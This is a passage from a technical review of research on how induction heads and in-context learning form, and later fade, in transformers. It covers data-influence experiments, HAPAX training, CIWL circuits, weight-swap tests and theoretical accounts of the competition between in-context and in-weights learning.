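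Here L(z) is the loss on the sequence, f measures how well the head performs its function, and H is the Hessian of the loss, which the researchers had to approximate. Both gradients are taken with respect to the head's own weights only, so the estimate leaves out any effect through earlier heads. A sequence gets a high score if training on it would move the head's weights in a direction that improves the head.

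The top 10% of training sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence. Many of these were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX, code and lines of meaningless characters repeated over and over.

Because an influence score is only an estimate, Chen and colleagues tested it by retraining the models. In some runs, they masked the gradients of selected sequences, so the model processed the text but didn't learn from it. In others, they inserted extra copies. Masking high-influence sequences, at most 10% of the total, delayed or held back the formation of induction heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Masking or duplicating random sequences had almost no effect.

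The scores eventually reached similar levels in all runs, so the selected documents affected when the heads formed but not whether they did. The researchers also masked 95% of the sequences at random while the heads were forming, and the score still rose. Pythia models process 1,024 sequences per update, so about 50 were left in each update, evidently enough for some progress.

Chen and colleagues found that high-influence sequences were spread evenly over the part of training they examined, with no sign that the sudden rise happens because the model encounters especially useful documents at that point. They also replaced the high-influence sequences from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with ones from steps 1,000 to 1,100, 1,300 to 1,400 or 1,900 to 2,000. All three replacements worked much better than random sequences. They conclude that the effect of the data accumulates steadily until the change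 occurs, and that repetitive documents make it happen sooner.

This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that extra weight on repeated patterns delayed induction heads if it came too early, because the two experiments changed different things. Chen and colleagues took documents from different stages and always gave them to the model in the same window, while Lee and colleagues changed when the model received the extra training signal. Useful documents can be equally common throughout the data even if the model benefits from them more at one stage than at another.

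Chen and colleagues then asked a language model to describe the patterns in the most influential sequences and write programs that generate similar text. Adding this synthetic text raised induction scores by about 10 to 16% at the end of the test period. Patterns found with the 14-million-parameter model worked better in the 160-million-parameter model than patterns found with the larger model. Synthetic text was more effective than natural high-influence text for up to 50,000 added sequences, but natural text was better at 100,000, perhaps because the synthetic patterns had become too uniform.

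The ICL score improved when the interventions strengthened induction heads and got worse when they weakened the heads. Chen and colleagues present this as causal evidence that induction heads support ICL, but say that other factors may contribute. Their ICL score is a version of the token-loss difference, which improves when a model gets better at copying, so the result doesn't show that the same data improve a model's ability to learn a task from examples.

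### Training without a reward for copying

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested that ability directly. They trained models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters using a method called HAPAX, which leaves a token out of the loss if that token completes a pair that has already occurred in the context. In "the dog saw the cat and the dog ran off", HAPAX leaves out only the second "dog". The model still receives that word as input but isn't trained to predict it.

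The 1-billion-parameter model trained on 41.7 billion tokens, and HAPAX masked 31.7% of them. Masking that many tokens might harm copying regardless of which ones were chosen, so Şahin and colleagues trained a control model with the same number of tokens masked at random. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. The loss of copying was therefore caused by which tokens HAPAX masked.

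They then tested ICL with five worked examples per prompt. In extractive tasks, the answer is one of the words in the question, for instance the first of five listed words. In abstractive tasks, the model has to supply an answer that isn't in the question, such as the capital of a country. At 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model was worse on all 28 extractive tasks. On the abstractive tasks, it held up:

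| Average accuracy on 34 abstractive tasks | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, standard examples | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| 1 billion parameters, no example has the correct answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |
| 2.8 billion parameters, standard examples | 23.0% | 25.2% |
| 2.8 billion parameters, no example has the correct answer | 18.4% | 30.3% |

The tests that exclude the correct answer from the examples are meant to prevent success by copying a label, but they may also favour a model that avoids repetition. On a sentiment task, the larger HAPAX model scored 28.8% with standard examples and 86.7% when no example had the correct answer. If the only choices are positive and negative and all the examples are positive, a model can correctly answer "negative" just by avoiding the label in the examples. Şahin and colleagues found signs of such avoidance in the smaller HAPAX model,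 where six of the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores lowered the score of the token that an induction head would copy.

Translation is a fairer comparison because the correct word rarely appears in the examples, and excluding it from them did not change the averages. The larger HAPAX model scored 13.3% on the translation tasks, compared with 9.6% for the ordinary model. Both scores are low, but they provide no evidence that abstractive ICL got worse.

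The timing was also similar. In two further pairs of runs, both models scored below 3% on abstractive tasks until about step 3,000 and then improved together, when tested with the answer excluded from the examples. But the loss difference between tokens 50 and 500 rose to 0.45 by step 1,600 in the ordinary models, while in the HAPAX models it stayed near zero and later turned negative, meaning the loss was higher at token 500 than at token 50. A researcher who used only this measure would have concluded that HAPAX prevented ICL.

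Some prefix matching remained under HAPAX. In the smaller ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads had prefix-matching scores above 0.8, compared with one in the HAPAX model, whose score rose gradually. The experiment therefore shows that abstractive ICL can develop without the sudden formation of many induction heads, but not that it can develop without any.

Şahin and colleagues changed the reward for copying in the training data after attempts to suppress induction heads directly had failed. In those attempts, the models still learned to copy as long as the data rewarded it. When the researchers penalised the usual attention pattern of induction heads, the model learned to copy by attending to a neighbouring position. When they reset induction heads to random weights during training, a 160-million-parameter model formed about three times as many as usual.

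### Comparing synthetic data with text

Results from synthetic tasks and text agree most closely on the role of repetition. Chan and colleagues found that ICL required bursty sequences in the character task, and Aoyama and colleagues found that induction heads required repeated pairs in language models. But a character in a bursty sequence has the same label each time it appears, so making sequences more bursty raises both the frequency and the reliability of repetition. The character task therefore can't show which matters more.

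The number of classes has no single counterpart in text. The nearest is vocabulary size, which Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, varied in an associative recall task. The model receives a list of pairs and has to recall the partner of a query item. They measured how long the loss stays on its initial plateau:

T = 0.55 × (vocabulary size)^0.79 × (number of pairs)^2.25

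In associative recall, doubling the vocabulary makes the plateau about 1.7 times as long, whereas more classes strengthened ICL in the character task. Both results can hold because the first concerns how soon a network learns to use the prompt, and the second concerns how much it relies on the prompt when it could also memorise the answer. Memorising doesn't help in associative recall, so a larger vocabulary only makes that task harder.

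Longer contexts also delay learning in the recall task but make induction heads form after fewer updates in text. Doubling the number of pairs in the recall task makes the plateau almost five times as long, roughly in line with the N² result of Muşat and colleagues. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to the extra tokens and repeated pairs in longer stretches of natural text, which outweigh the added difficulty of finding the right pair. The recall experiments behind the formula excluded repetition of the query. Zucchet and colleagues also report that repetition in the training data speeds up learning, which agrees with the language results.

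Zipf-distributed frequencies had different effects in the two settings. In text-like data, they helped induction heads form when repetition was barely sufficient. In the character task, ICL was strongest when all classes were equally common, and the skew weakened it while making IWL possible. Chan and colleagues therefore offer evidence that a Zipf distribution allows ICL and IWL to coexist, not that it causes ICL.

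The competition between ICL and IWL is hard to reproduce in text. In the character task, the weights can store an answer to every query, bursty sequences also include the answer in the context, and experimenters can set how often each is available. Musat and colleagues keep this structure in their theory of how data statistics govern the competition. Common tokens have fixed partners that the weights can store, and rare tokens have none. Natural text has no such clear division, and contexts of 1,024 tokens or more nearly always contain at least one repeated pair that a model can use for copying. Changing the mix of data is therefore more likely to affect how soon induction heads form, and how strong they become, than to prevent them from forming.

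## Training until in-context learning fades, and finding what changed

Chan and colleagues stopped training on the character task at 500,000 steps, before in-context learning (ICL) had peaked in networks trained only on bursty sequences. In 2023, Singh and colleagues trained the same kind of network for much longer, usually 50 million steps. Accuracy on the ICL evaluator peaked and then slowly declined, while the training loss kept falling and accuracy on the in-weights learning (IWL) evaluator rose slowly.

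The default network had 12 layers and vectors of 64 numbers. It trained on 1,600 characters with 20 drawings each, and every training sequence was bursty. At 32 sequences per step, 50 million steps come to 1.6 billion sequences, out of roughly 10²⁷ possible ones. The same sequence therefore almost never appeared twice, but each drawing appeared about 450,000 times, which gave the network many chances to store its label.

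Chan and colleagues had already seen ICL fade when some of the training sequences were not bursty. This was expected, because copying can't solve a sequence whose prompt lacks the query's character. In the longer runs, ICL faded even though copying worked on every training sequence.

### What changes the peak and the decline

Singh and colleagues varied the network and the data, with two random seeds per setting.

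| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect | About as steep |
| Longer vectors (a wider network) | Higher | More gradual |
| More drawings per class (10, 15, 20) | Higher | Steeper |
| More classes | Higher | More gradual |
| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | Much later | More gradual |
| Zipf exponent of 2 | ICL never appeared | None to measure |
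| Language-model embeddings instead of drawings | Lower and earlier | Sooner |

Adding layers did not stop in-context learning from fading, and the 18-layer network had a lower peak than the 12-layer one. To compare adding classes with adding drawings per class, the researchers kept the total at 256,000 drawings. A network trained on 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each reached a higher peak and declined more gradually than one trained on 1,600 classes with 160 drawings each. They suggest that this is because each class appears less often when there are more classes. The peak was also lower with 160 drawings per class than with 20, so extra variation within a class helps only up to a point.

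For the embedding experiment, they took the vectors that represent tokens in LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, and grouped similar ones into 3,200 classes of five. ICL was more fragile on these data. It never appeared from at least one random start, but whenever it did appear, it later faded. This shows that fading doesn't depend on images, although the task was still to match labeled examples and the networks never trained on text.

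A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed the peak so much that ICL would take far more training to disappear. Singh and colleagues suggest that the skew of natural language and its large number of distinct items may explain why nobody had documented the same loss in large language models.

### Keeping in-context learning

The most reliable remedy they found was L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights by adding a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. As they increased this multiple to 0.0001, the decline in ICL levelled out, and accuracy on the IWL evaluator rose and then fell instead. They infer that the ICL circuit needs smaller weights than the IWL circuit. Above 0.0001, ICL became transient again and the networks learned no IWL.

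They also applied the penalty to different parts of the network separately. ICL still faded when they penalised only the attention layers, but it lasted longer when they penalised only the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) or only the image encoder. Earlier research had located stored associations in MLPs, so this result fits the idea that ICL fades because it competes with IWL.

The effect of width supports the same idea. On data that allowed both ICL and IWL, ICL lasted longer in wider networks, perhaps because the two circuits had less need to compete for space in the residual stream. The effect of width on each skill separately doesn't explain this. When the team trained some networks on data that only ICL could solve and others on data that only IWL could solve, wider networks were consistently better at IWL but not at ICL. On that basis, wider networks should have switched to IWL sooner.

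Regularisation preserved ICL but kept IWL weak or absent. In 2023, the only way the team knew to get both in one network was to stop training at the right time. Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) proposed another method, weight forgetting, in *Dual Process Learning*. They reset the network's token embeddings at intervals during training, which erases associations stored there and forces the network to keep using the prompt. If the resets stop partway through training, the network can then store associations for common tokens while still using the prompt for unfamiliar ones.

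How a network gets its depth may also matter. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary 12-layer network with two alternatives on the character task. One started with four layers and grew to 12 by duplicating its middle layers at steps 50,000 and 100,000. The other had four layers and ran through them three times. Both kept more of their ICL and learned less IWL than the ordinary 12-layer network. But the grown network performed much like an ordinary four-layer one, so its shallow start may explain most of its advantage.

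### Replications in other settings

In their comparison, Kapl and colleagues also replicated the fading. They trained four copies of each network for 40 million steps on 1,613 characters and tested ICL on ten characters kept out of training. ICL again rose early and declined gradually as IWL improved. The networks had no stored labels for the ten test characters, so the decline can't have come from old labels overriding the ones in the prompt.

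In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) reproduced the fading in a much smaller network, with a single attention head followed by an MLP. Its inputs were points on a sphere divided into five classes, and each prompt contained 30 labeled points and a query. They trained the network on only a fixed set of divisions, so it could either memorise them or work out the current one from the prompt.

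| Divisions used in training | ICL on new divisions |
|---|---|
| 2 | Hardly appeared |
| 4, 8 or 16 | Appeared, then faded |
| 512 or 2,048 | More persistent |

Because the model had only one attention layer, they could inspect its weights directly. With 16 divisions, the weights at the peak of ICL resembled a solution they had derived mathematically, in which the head compares the query with the points in the prompt and gives nearby points more influence on the answer. By the end of training, the weights no longer resembled this solution. The mechanism had therefore changed along with the test score, although the MLP made the final solution hard to interpret.

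He and colleagues (2024) also saw ICL fade in networks trained on modular arithmetic. These replications make it unlikely that fading is specific to one dataset. But they all use small networks and tasks where memorising is possible. The number of divisions or classes also strongly affects whether ICL fades within the run.

### The strategy that takes over

To find out what had changed inside the network, Singh and colleagues looked for the smallest transformer that showed the same rise and fall. They settled on one with two attention layers, eight heads in each, and no MLPs. They tested this network with the Flip evaluator, where the prompt swaps the trained labels of two characters.

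ICL dominated early on. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the network could use both ICL and context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL), but gradually shifted towards CIWL. Flip accuracy then fell to zero, meaning that the network consistently gave the label it had learned in training. The small network finished this transition in about 625,000 steps (20 million sequences), far sooner than the 12-layer one.

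The starting weights affected the timing but not the shape of the curves. Position encoding mattered more. ICL appeared in this small network only when the network could learn its own vector for each position, and never with the standard sinusoidal or rotary encodings. Singh and colleagues suspect that those encodings make it hard for the first layer to form previous-token heads. Larger networks don't have this restriction.

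CIWL uses stored rules of the skip-trigram kind. If training paired character X with label 24, the rule is

… 24 … X → 24

When the query is X, second-layer heads attend to the label 24 wherever it appears in the prompt, even after a drawing of another character, and copy it to the output. With 12,800 characters and only eight heads in the layer, each head must take part in many of these rules. On average, a head put only about 0.8 of its attention on the correct label, which may be because so few heads store so many rules.

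A single attention layer is enough for a skip-trigram, and Singh and colleagues confirmed that a one-layer network learns CIWL as well as the two-layer network does, though, as expected, it never develops ICL. They were therefore surprised that the second layer of the two-layer network depended heavily on the first. They removed the first layer's output from one route at a time, leaving the others intact, and measured accuracy on CIWL sequences, where chance is 50%.

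| Route from which they removed the first layer's output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Straight to the network's output | 98.5% |
| The second layer's queries | 95.4% |
| The second layer's values | 59.3% |
| The second layer's keys | 57.5% |

The first layer adds almost nothing to the answer directly, but the second layer needs its contribution to the keys to find the right label and its contribution to the values to copy that label properly. An ICL circuit also needs its first layer to supply information to the keys, so Singh and colleagues asked whether CIWL had taken over parts of the earlier circuit.

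### A change in the first layer

The attention patterns suggested that the first layer had changed. While the network used ICL, some first-layer heads attended from each label to the drawing just before it, as previous-token heads do. Later, the first-layer heads attended from each label to the label itself. The second-layer heads still matched the query against what the first layer had written at each label and copied the best-matching label.

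The earlier Flip example shows how this changes the answer. Training had paired X with 24 and Y with 25, but the prompt pairs X with 25 and Y with 24, and the query is X.

| | While ICL dominates | While CIWL dominates |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer heads attend from a label to | The drawing before it | The label itself |
| Information at label 25 | "A drawing of X came before" | "This label belongs to Y" |
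| Information at label 24 | "A drawing of Y came before" | "This label belongs to X" |
| Label that matches the query X | 25 | 24 |

The right-hand column is partly a hypothesis. Singh and colleagues believe the first layer learns to translate each label into a typical representation of its character, which the second layer can compare with the query. They couldn't read this translation directly from the weights.

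Better evidence comes from swapping weights between checkpoints of the same run. In one test, the second layer and output weights of every checkpoint were replaced with those from the end of training. Apart from the initial plateau, the curves on all the evaluators barely changed. ICL still rose and fell at the usual times, even though the second layer came from a network that had stopped using ICL.

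In the other test, they copied the input embeddings and first layer from one checkpoint into all the later ones. The later checkpoints then behaved almost exactly like the earlier one. For example, they kept using ICL when their first layer came from the peak of ICL.

Together, the two tests locate the switch in the first half of the network. Attention patterns alone could not have done this, because they show only where heads attend. The swaps work because all the weights come from one training run, so the two layers use the same directions in the residual stream.

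The second-layer heads therefore outlast the ability they first supported. An analyst with only the final checkpoint would find heads that pick out the correct label on ordinary training sequences and copy it, much as induction heads do. The analyst would have to examine the first layer, or run a test such as Flip, to discover that the network no longer learns the pairing from the prompt.

### Why in-context learning forms at all

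The network doesn't need to learn ICL before it can learn CIWL. When Singh and colleagues prevented first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, ICL never formed, but CIWL developed at nearly the usual pace. This leaves the puzzle of why ICL appears first if training ends in CIWL.

Another possibility is that a random network happens to start close to an ICL circuit. The team found that first-layer heads 1, 4 and 7 were responsible for ICL in the main run. They then restarted training from the same initial weights with those heads switched off. Other heads took over the function, and ICL appeared only slightly later.

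They favour the explanation that learning CIWL helps ICL to form. They trained the network on data where only ICL would work, by assigning labels to characters at random in every sequence. The network learned very slowly. According to slides about the work by Singh and colleagues, its loss stayed near ln 2, the same plateau as in the clamping experiments. ICL thus formed faster on the original data, where the network could also use CIWL, than on data where only ICL worked.

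They then trained on the ICL-only data again, but with the second layer and output weights fixed at their final values from the original run. This time the network learned ICL quickly. It had only the first layer left to learn, which fits the earlier finding that the loss plateaus while several parts of a circuit still have to develop together.

The second layer used in this experiment came from the end of the original run, which had passed through a period of ICL, so it might have retained something from that period. To rule this out, Singh and colleagues trained another network on data that CIWL could solve and ICL could not. They took second layers from various points in that run, fixed them in new networks and trained the rest of each network on the ICL-only data.

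| Training of the second layer on CIWL-only data | Did ICL form in the new network? |
|---|---|
| Less than about 10 million sequences | No |
| About 10 to 32 million sequences | Yes |
| More than about 32 million sequences | No |

A second layer that had never taken part in ICL could therefore help ICL to form, but only for a limited period. Before that period, it had presumably not yet learned to match and copy, and afterwards, the team thinks, it had become too specialised for CIWL. The final second layer of the original run had still worked, perhaps because training on data where ICL was also useful had kept it compatible with ICL.

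In a last variation, they took whole networks from the CIWL-only run and continued training them on the original bursty data. Networks from early in the run developed ICL and then lost it. Those from late in the run already had a complete CIWL circuit and never developed ICL.

This may explain why some datasets never produce ICL. The two-layer network never showed ICL when trained on 1,600 characters with only five drawings of each. The team hypothesizes that CIWL forms so quickly on such data that ICL has no time to appear. ICL would then emerge only if it lowers the loss, shares parts with the circuit the network is already building, and can form before that circuit is complete.

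The team calls this relationship "coopetition", a term from game theory for rivals that also cooperate. The two strategies cooperate in the second layer, because both use the same heads, but compete in the first, where a head can't attend fully to both the previous token and the current one.

### A loss function with two competing circuits

Singh and colleagues condensed this account into a small mathematical model. It has four vectors, **a**, **b**, **c** and **d**, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce

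L = (E_ICL + μ) · E_CIWL + α‖**a** ⊗ **d**‖²

where

E_ICL = ‖**a*** ⊗ **b*** ⊗ **c*** − **a** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c**‖²

E_CIWL = ‖**d*** ⊗ **b*** ⊗ **c*** − **d** ⊗ **b** ⊗ **c**‖²

The starred vectors are the target values. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. Each part of the loss corresponds to something in the transformer:

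- E_ICL is the error of the ICL circuit. Vector **a** represents the first layer in its previous-token role, and **b** and **c** represent the second layer.
- E_CIWL is the error of the CIWL circuit, which uses the same **b** and **c**. Vector **d** represents the first layer when it attends to the labels themselves.
- The two errors are multiplied because either strategy can solve the task. If μ is zero, eliminating one error is enough to bring the product to zero.
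- The constant μ makes ICL slightly worse in the long run. Even a perfect ICL circuit leaves a loss of μ · E_CIWL.
- The last term represents competition. It is zero only if **a** or **d** is zero, and α sets its strength.

In the main simulation, **a**, **b** and **c** have 20 entries each and **d** has 160. Longer vectors take longer to learn, so CIWL develops more slowly than ICL. Both μ and α are 0.1. The ICL error drops quickly, then rises as **d** develops, while the CIWL error goes to zero. The pattern was largely the same across 12 random starts, except that some simulations never left the initial plateau.

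A reduced version shows how the loss can keep falling while ICL disappears. Suppose the network has already learned **b** and **c**, and replace **a** and **d** with single numbers whose targets are 1. The loss is then

L = ((1 − a)² + 0.1) · (1 − d)² + 0.1a²d²

For each value of d, the table gives the value of *a* that makes the loss as small as possible.

| d | Best value of *a* | ICL error | Loss |
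|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.029 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, ICL is perfect, but a loss of 0.1 remains, and only increasing d can reduce it. At d = 0.5, ICL has barely changed. Beyond that point, the competition term means that lowering *a* reduces the loss, so ICL collapses while the loss continues to fall. If μ is zero, the loss in the first row is already zero, so training does not increase d and ICL remains.

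The team built the model to reproduce the fading, so its doing so only weakly supports their explanation. But the model also showed something they had not looked for. When ICL was almost complete, at about 5,000 iterations, the CIWL error rose briefly before falling again. They then checked the transformer and found a similar dip in its progress on CIWL sequences, although they don't fully understand the cause.

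### Making in-context learning last

The model led to a testable prediction that ICL should persist if it forms faster than CIWL and is just as good in the long run (μ = 0). The next step was to find out what makes ICL slightly worse in the character task.

To use ICL, the network has to match the query with a different drawing of the same character, and that drawing changes from one sequence to the next. With CIWL, it matches the query with a label that is always the same. Attention never concentrates entirely on one position, so an imperfect match leaves a little loss. The team had already suggested in 2023 that this could be why training eventually favours stored labels.

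They therefore changed the training data so that the matching drawing in the prompt was identical to the query. This made ICL easier but left CIWL as hard as before, because each character still had 20 drawings with the same label. In the two-layer network, ICL now persisted, and accuracy on the Flip evaluator approached 1, whereas it had fallen to zero on the ordinary data.

They repeated the experiment with the 12-layer network from 2023, using prompts in which three of the eight labeled drawings were identical to the query. Flip accuracy again stayed high, with no sign of a decline. But the evidence is weaker here because ICL fades much more slowly in the larger network, and it had only partly faded in the comparison run with ordinary data when training stopped. Exact matches prevented the partial decline seen in that run, but it remains unknown whether ICL would survive training long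 enough for the network trained on ordinary data to lose it completely.

The lasting ability may also be narrower than the one that faded. A network that only has to find an identical drawing can succeed by comparing images exactly, without learning to recognize when two people have drawn the same character. However, exact matches do occur naturally in text, where a repeated word is usually the same token each time.

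### Real fading, short runs and unreliable tests

A flat ICL curve shows only that the ability has lasted so far. Chan and colleagues' runs were 1% as long as the runs that later revealed the decline. Step counts can also mislead, because developers usually lower the learning rate during training. In the 2023 schedule, the rate at step 50 million was a tenth of the rate at step 500,000, so the network changed much less per step. A curve that flattens late in such a run may be flat because the updates are smaller, not because the circuit is stable.

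The most useful safeguard is a comparison run in which ICL is known to fade. If a remedy keeps ICL high until well after the comparison network has lost it, the remedy has at least delayed the loss considerably. The two-layer experiment with identical drawings meets this standard, but the 12-layer experiment does not yet. Singh and colleagues accordingly claim only that L2 regularisation may eliminate fading on the timescales they tested.

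A decline can also be temporary, so a researcher who stops training at the low point could mistake it for a permanent loss. When Singh and colleagues added MLPs to the two-layer network and trained it on 12,800 classes with five drawings each, ICL faded and then came back. They couldn't tell where such networks would end up, and restricted their main analysis to networks without MLPs.

Even a lasting decline in ICL accuracy may result more from the test than from a loss of ICL, because unfamiliar prompts may disrupt a network more as it adapts to its training sequences. On the standard ICL evaluator, a disrupted network and one that has lost ICL would both score about 50%. The Flip evaluator distinguishes the two cases better, because a network scores near zero only if it chooses the trained label almost every time. In the two-layer network, Flip accuracy fell to zero while accuracy on the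 CIWL evaluator approached 1, which is hard to explain by disruption.

Weight swapping also tests whether the ICL scores fell because the evaluator stopped working on late checkpoints. If it had, replacing their first layer with an earlier one should not have helped. The swap returned the scores to their earlier level, so the later second layer could still handle the test prompts. The same check would be useful for any network whose score declines, if researchers have saved the earlier checkpoints.

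In language models, the token-loss difference can fall while the model gets better at learning from examples. Kapl and colleagues observed this in models with up to 3 billion parameters. During training, the gap in loss between tokens near position 50 and tokens near position 500 narrowed, which would normally count as weaker ICL, but performance on 19 tasks with ten worked examples per prompt improved. The gap narrowed because predictions improved more at early positions than at late ones. A claim that ICL has faded in a language model should therefore include separate loss curves for early and late positions and a direct test of learning from examples.

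## Choosing between explanations of the fading

According to Singh and colleagues, in-context learning (ICL) fades in their two-layer network because context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) uses the same second layer and reaches a slightly lower loss. Five other accounts are based on different tasks and models, and they differ on the cause.

Each explanation has to account for both why in-context learning first appears and why it later fades. The fading is unsurprising in regression, where the memorising solution has the lower training loss. In the character task, both strategies can in principle bring the loss to zero, so something else must favour the one that relies on stored labels.

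### Learning speeds and a penalty on attention

In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Alex Nguyen and Gautam Reddy attribute fading to memorization, which develops slowly but eventually catches up with in-context learning. They trained a transformer with one attention layer and a three-layer MLP on K items, each a random vector with a fixed label of +1 or −1. A prompt contained N = 100 labeled items and a query identical to one of them, so the attention layer could copy the label from the prompt or the MLP could recall it.

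They then analysed a simpler model in which the attention head and the MLP each add a number to the score of a label. Two parameters describe the head: β sets how sharply it matches the query to its copy, and w sets how much the copied label counts. Early in training, they grow at these rates:

dw/dt = (c₁/N) · (e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) · we^β

Here c₁ is the average probability that the MLP gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is another number between 0 and 1 that depends on the MLP. As the MLP memorises the labels, c₁ falls and the head learns more slowly. ICL therefore forms only if it does so before the MLP has memorised nearly all the labels.

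Nguyen and Reddy's MLP was large enough to memorise every dataset they tried, from 500 to 50,000 items, so a lack of capacity can't explain why ICL formed. The time the MLP needed to memorise a dataset of K items grew roughly as K^0.7. They predicted from this that the number of items needed for ICL would grow as N^1.43, and they measured an exponent of 1.41 in the transformer.

Once ICL has formed, it removes most of the loss, and memorising slows by a factor of e^(−w). Without a penalty on w, the head keeps getting stronger and ICL lasts. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the loss is approximately

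L ≈ c₃e^(−w) + λw²/2

where c₃ is large while the MLP has much left to memorise and falls towards zero as it finishes. The loss is lowest when we^w = c₃/λ. For λ = 0.001, this gives the following values:

| c₃ | Best value of w | Probability of the right label from attention alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.25 | 99.5% |
| 0.1 | 3.39 | 96.7% |
| 0.01 | 1.75 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.57 | 64% |

The formula assumes a large w, so the last row is only a rough guide. In the first row, memorising is about 190 times slower than normal, which would explain why ICL fades so slowly. As the MLP improves, a strong attention head lowers the loss less but incurs the same penalty as before, so training weakens it.

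Nguyen and Reddy tested six predictions on the original transformer, one of them about fading. In runs where ICL faded, the losses on ICL and IWL sequences were related as predicted. But ICL faded only when Nguyen and Reddy penalised the attention head more heavily than the MLP.

Singh and colleagues' weight-penalty experiments fit this account when the penalty covered only the attention layers or only the MLPs. But ICL also faded with no penalty, and a moderate penalty on all weights preserved it. Nguyen and Reddy reply that a global penalty's effects on different circuits are hard to separate. Their analysis shows that penalizing the induction mechanism can make ICL fade, but fading evidently doesn't require a penalty.

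### The lower error on each class

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain fading without a weight penalty. (Bryan Chan led this work, and Stephanie Chan led the 2022 character experiments.) Their model combines two predictors:

prediction = α · g + (1 − α) · h

The in-weights predictor g uses only the query and stores a separate answer for each possible input. The in-context predictor h averages the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to items that resemble the query. α can differ for every input, and its best value selects the predictor with the lower error on new data.

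The in-weights predictor starts badly on a class it has rarely seen. With C possible labels and Nₓ training examples of the input, its loss exceeds the best achievable value by about

(C − 1)/2 · ln(Nₓ)/Nₓ

The in-context predictor needs no earlier examples of the class, but it can't completely ignore irrelevant labels. If k of the L labels in the prompt are irrelevant, its loss is at least

k(1 − εC) / (k + (L − k)e^(2√B)) + ε(C − 1)

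where B limits how sharply it can match items, and ε is a small probability that it always gives to every label.

Bryan Chan and colleagues illustrate these bounds with ten labels, eight labeled items per prompt, B = 1, ε = 0.001, and a class whose usual label is right 99.9% of the time. With one irrelevant label, the in-context predictor's loss can't go below about 0.028. The in-weights predictor's loss eventually reaches about 0.010, and by the formula above it falls below 0.028 after roughly 1,900 examples of the class. With four irrelevant labels, the in-context limit is 0.127, and the in-weights predictor's loss falls below it after about 200 examples. These figures are rough because the formula leaves out smaller terms.

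ICL therefore helps most with rare classes. As training continues, even these accumulate examples, and recall becomes better for one class after another. In this model, the network predicts each example before learning from it, so its running loss can stand in for its error on new data, which it can't measure directly. Bryan Chan and colleagues prove that the average loss approaches that of the best fixed combination if the update rules for α and g meet a standard condition.

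On this account, ICL should not fade if it stays as accurate as recall. The team reports transformer runs in which the two were equally good and ICL persisted, sometimes alongside IWL. They concede that fading is harder to explain when both strategies can do equally well, as in the character task, and say it may then depend on how accurate each is after a finite amount of training. They also fine-tuned Gemini Nano 1, a small Google language model, to memorise certain data, which weakened its ICL. Memorising can therefore displace ICL in a language model, but the experiment didn't test whether the difference in error is the reason.

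The experiment with identical drawings by Singh and colleagues supports this account, since ICL persisted once copying left less error.

Kapl and colleagues found that ICL also declined on ten characters that they had kept out of training. This decline is harder to explain. Because α can differ for every input, the model should still choose ICL for a character it has never seen and has no label for. Either the mechanism decays when the network no longer uses it on familiar characters, or the preference for recall spreads to unfamiliar ones. The equation for the two predictors includes neither effect.

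### Loss against complexity in regression

Both accounts concern labels. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied fading in regression, where the generalising solution is ridge regression. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on eight-dimensional tasks, with up to 16 examples per prompt. They varied the number of training tasks, M, from 1 to 32,768, and trained one further model on a new task for every sequence.

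| Training tasks | Error on new tasks during training | Solution at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | No dip towards ridge regression | Memorising |
| 6 or 8 | Partial dip, then a rise | Memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Fell towards the error of ridge regression, then rose | Memorising |
| 182 or 256 | Fell, then partly rose | Between the two |
| 362 or more | Fell and stayed low | Ridge regression |

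To see how the networks' behaviour developed, Carroll and colleagues recorded the predictions of every checkpoint of every model on the same 512 sequences, which came from a task that all the training sets included. They then used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the predictions varied most.

The second of these directions roughly separated ridge regression from the memorising solution, although the analysis used neither formula. Networks trained on few tasks went straight to the memorising solution, while those trained on more tasks bent further towards ridge regression before reaching it. The two leading directions explained only 27.5% of the variation, so the plotted paths leave out most of the differences between checkpoints.

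Carroll and colleagues explain these paths by the tradeoff between loss and the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how complex a solution is. Suppose the memorising solution has a loss lower by ΔL and an LLC higher by Δλ. Bayesian inference prefers ridge regression at first and switches when the number of samples n satisfies

n · ΔL = Δλ · ln n

With the invented values ΔL = 0.001 and Δλ = 50, the two sides are equal when n / ln n = 50,000, which gives n ≈ 670,000. Each side is then about 670. For smaller n, the memorising solution's extra complexity outweighs its lower loss.

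| ΔL | Δλ | Samples at the crossover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50 | 670,000 |
| 0.0005 | 50 | 1.4 million |
| 0.0005 | 100 | 3.0 million |

More training tasks should make the memorising solution more complex and bring its loss closer to ridge regression's. Both changes delay the crossover. With very few tasks, the memorising solution has lower loss and a lower LLC, so ridge regression never has an advantage.

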